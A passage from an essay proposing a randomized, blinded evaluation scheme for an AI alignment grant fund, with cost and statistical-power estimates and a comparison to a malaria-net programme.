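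The fund names one outcome for each of the 260 proposals it funds or enters in the draw. That outcome would show that outsiders were relying on the work within two years. A grantmaker, two outside forecasters and an AI system each estimate the chance of that outcome with and without the grant. They also estimate the chance that the project will do harm. Someone who made none of the forecasts scores them later.

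Two years after each round, the evaluator prepares files on all 120 proposals from the draw and on a random 60 of the other 140 grants. Four graders score each file without knowing which projects the fund paid for. People who lost the draw stay in the unfunded group even if they later find money, because moving them would bias the comparison. Anyone can nominate an exceptional grant from the full list.

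Grading 180 files costs about $430,000, at 16 hours a file and $150 an hour. Having three people each spend an hour forecasting the results of each of 260 proposals costs about $120,000 at the same rate. With $250,000 allowed for a manager and for payments to unsuccessful applicants who answer questions, the total is about $800,000 a year, or 0.8 percent of the money granted.

After three rounds, the draw would have produced 180 winners and 180 losers. If outsiders adopt 20 percent of the losers' work and 33 percent of the winners', the evaluator would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The fund would also have made 600 grants by then. If graders recognise 12 of them as great successes, the true rate of great successes is probably between about 1 and 3.5 percent. This estimate is rough, but no alignment funder has published a better one.

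The last results would arrive in about five years, which is too late for a donor who expects decisive developments in 2027. That donor can still pay for a review of grants from 2023 and 2024 with the names hidden, which would take months, and ask for forecasts that resolve within half a year. The funds have little staff time, so the outside evaluator should do most of the work. The fund should be ready to end any project that turns out to be dangerous, even if doing so spoils the data.

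A donor could hold a malaria programme of the same size to the same standard.

| | Alignment fund | Malaria nets |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the grant | Chance that outsiders rely on the work | Cost per net, number of children using one, and deaths averted |
| Comparison | Winners and losers of the draw | Districts that receive nets early and districts that receive them later |
| Independent check | Graders who don't know who paid | Household surveys by a team the charity didn't hire |
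| Main result | Additional research that outsiders use | Lives saved |
| What remains uncertain | How much that research lowers the risk | How well the estimate applies in other places |

At $5,000 per life, the malaria programme would save about 20,000 people for $100 million, and lookbacks like GiveWell's could correct that figure. Suppose the alignment fund finds from the draw that outsiders use the work from 33 percent of its grants, and would have used the work from 20 percent without its money. If that result holds for all 200 grants, the fund has added 26 pieces of useful research a year. To save as many present lives in expectation as the malaria programme, each piece would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about one in 10 million. Graders could at least discuss whether a particular method used at a particular company plausibly does that.
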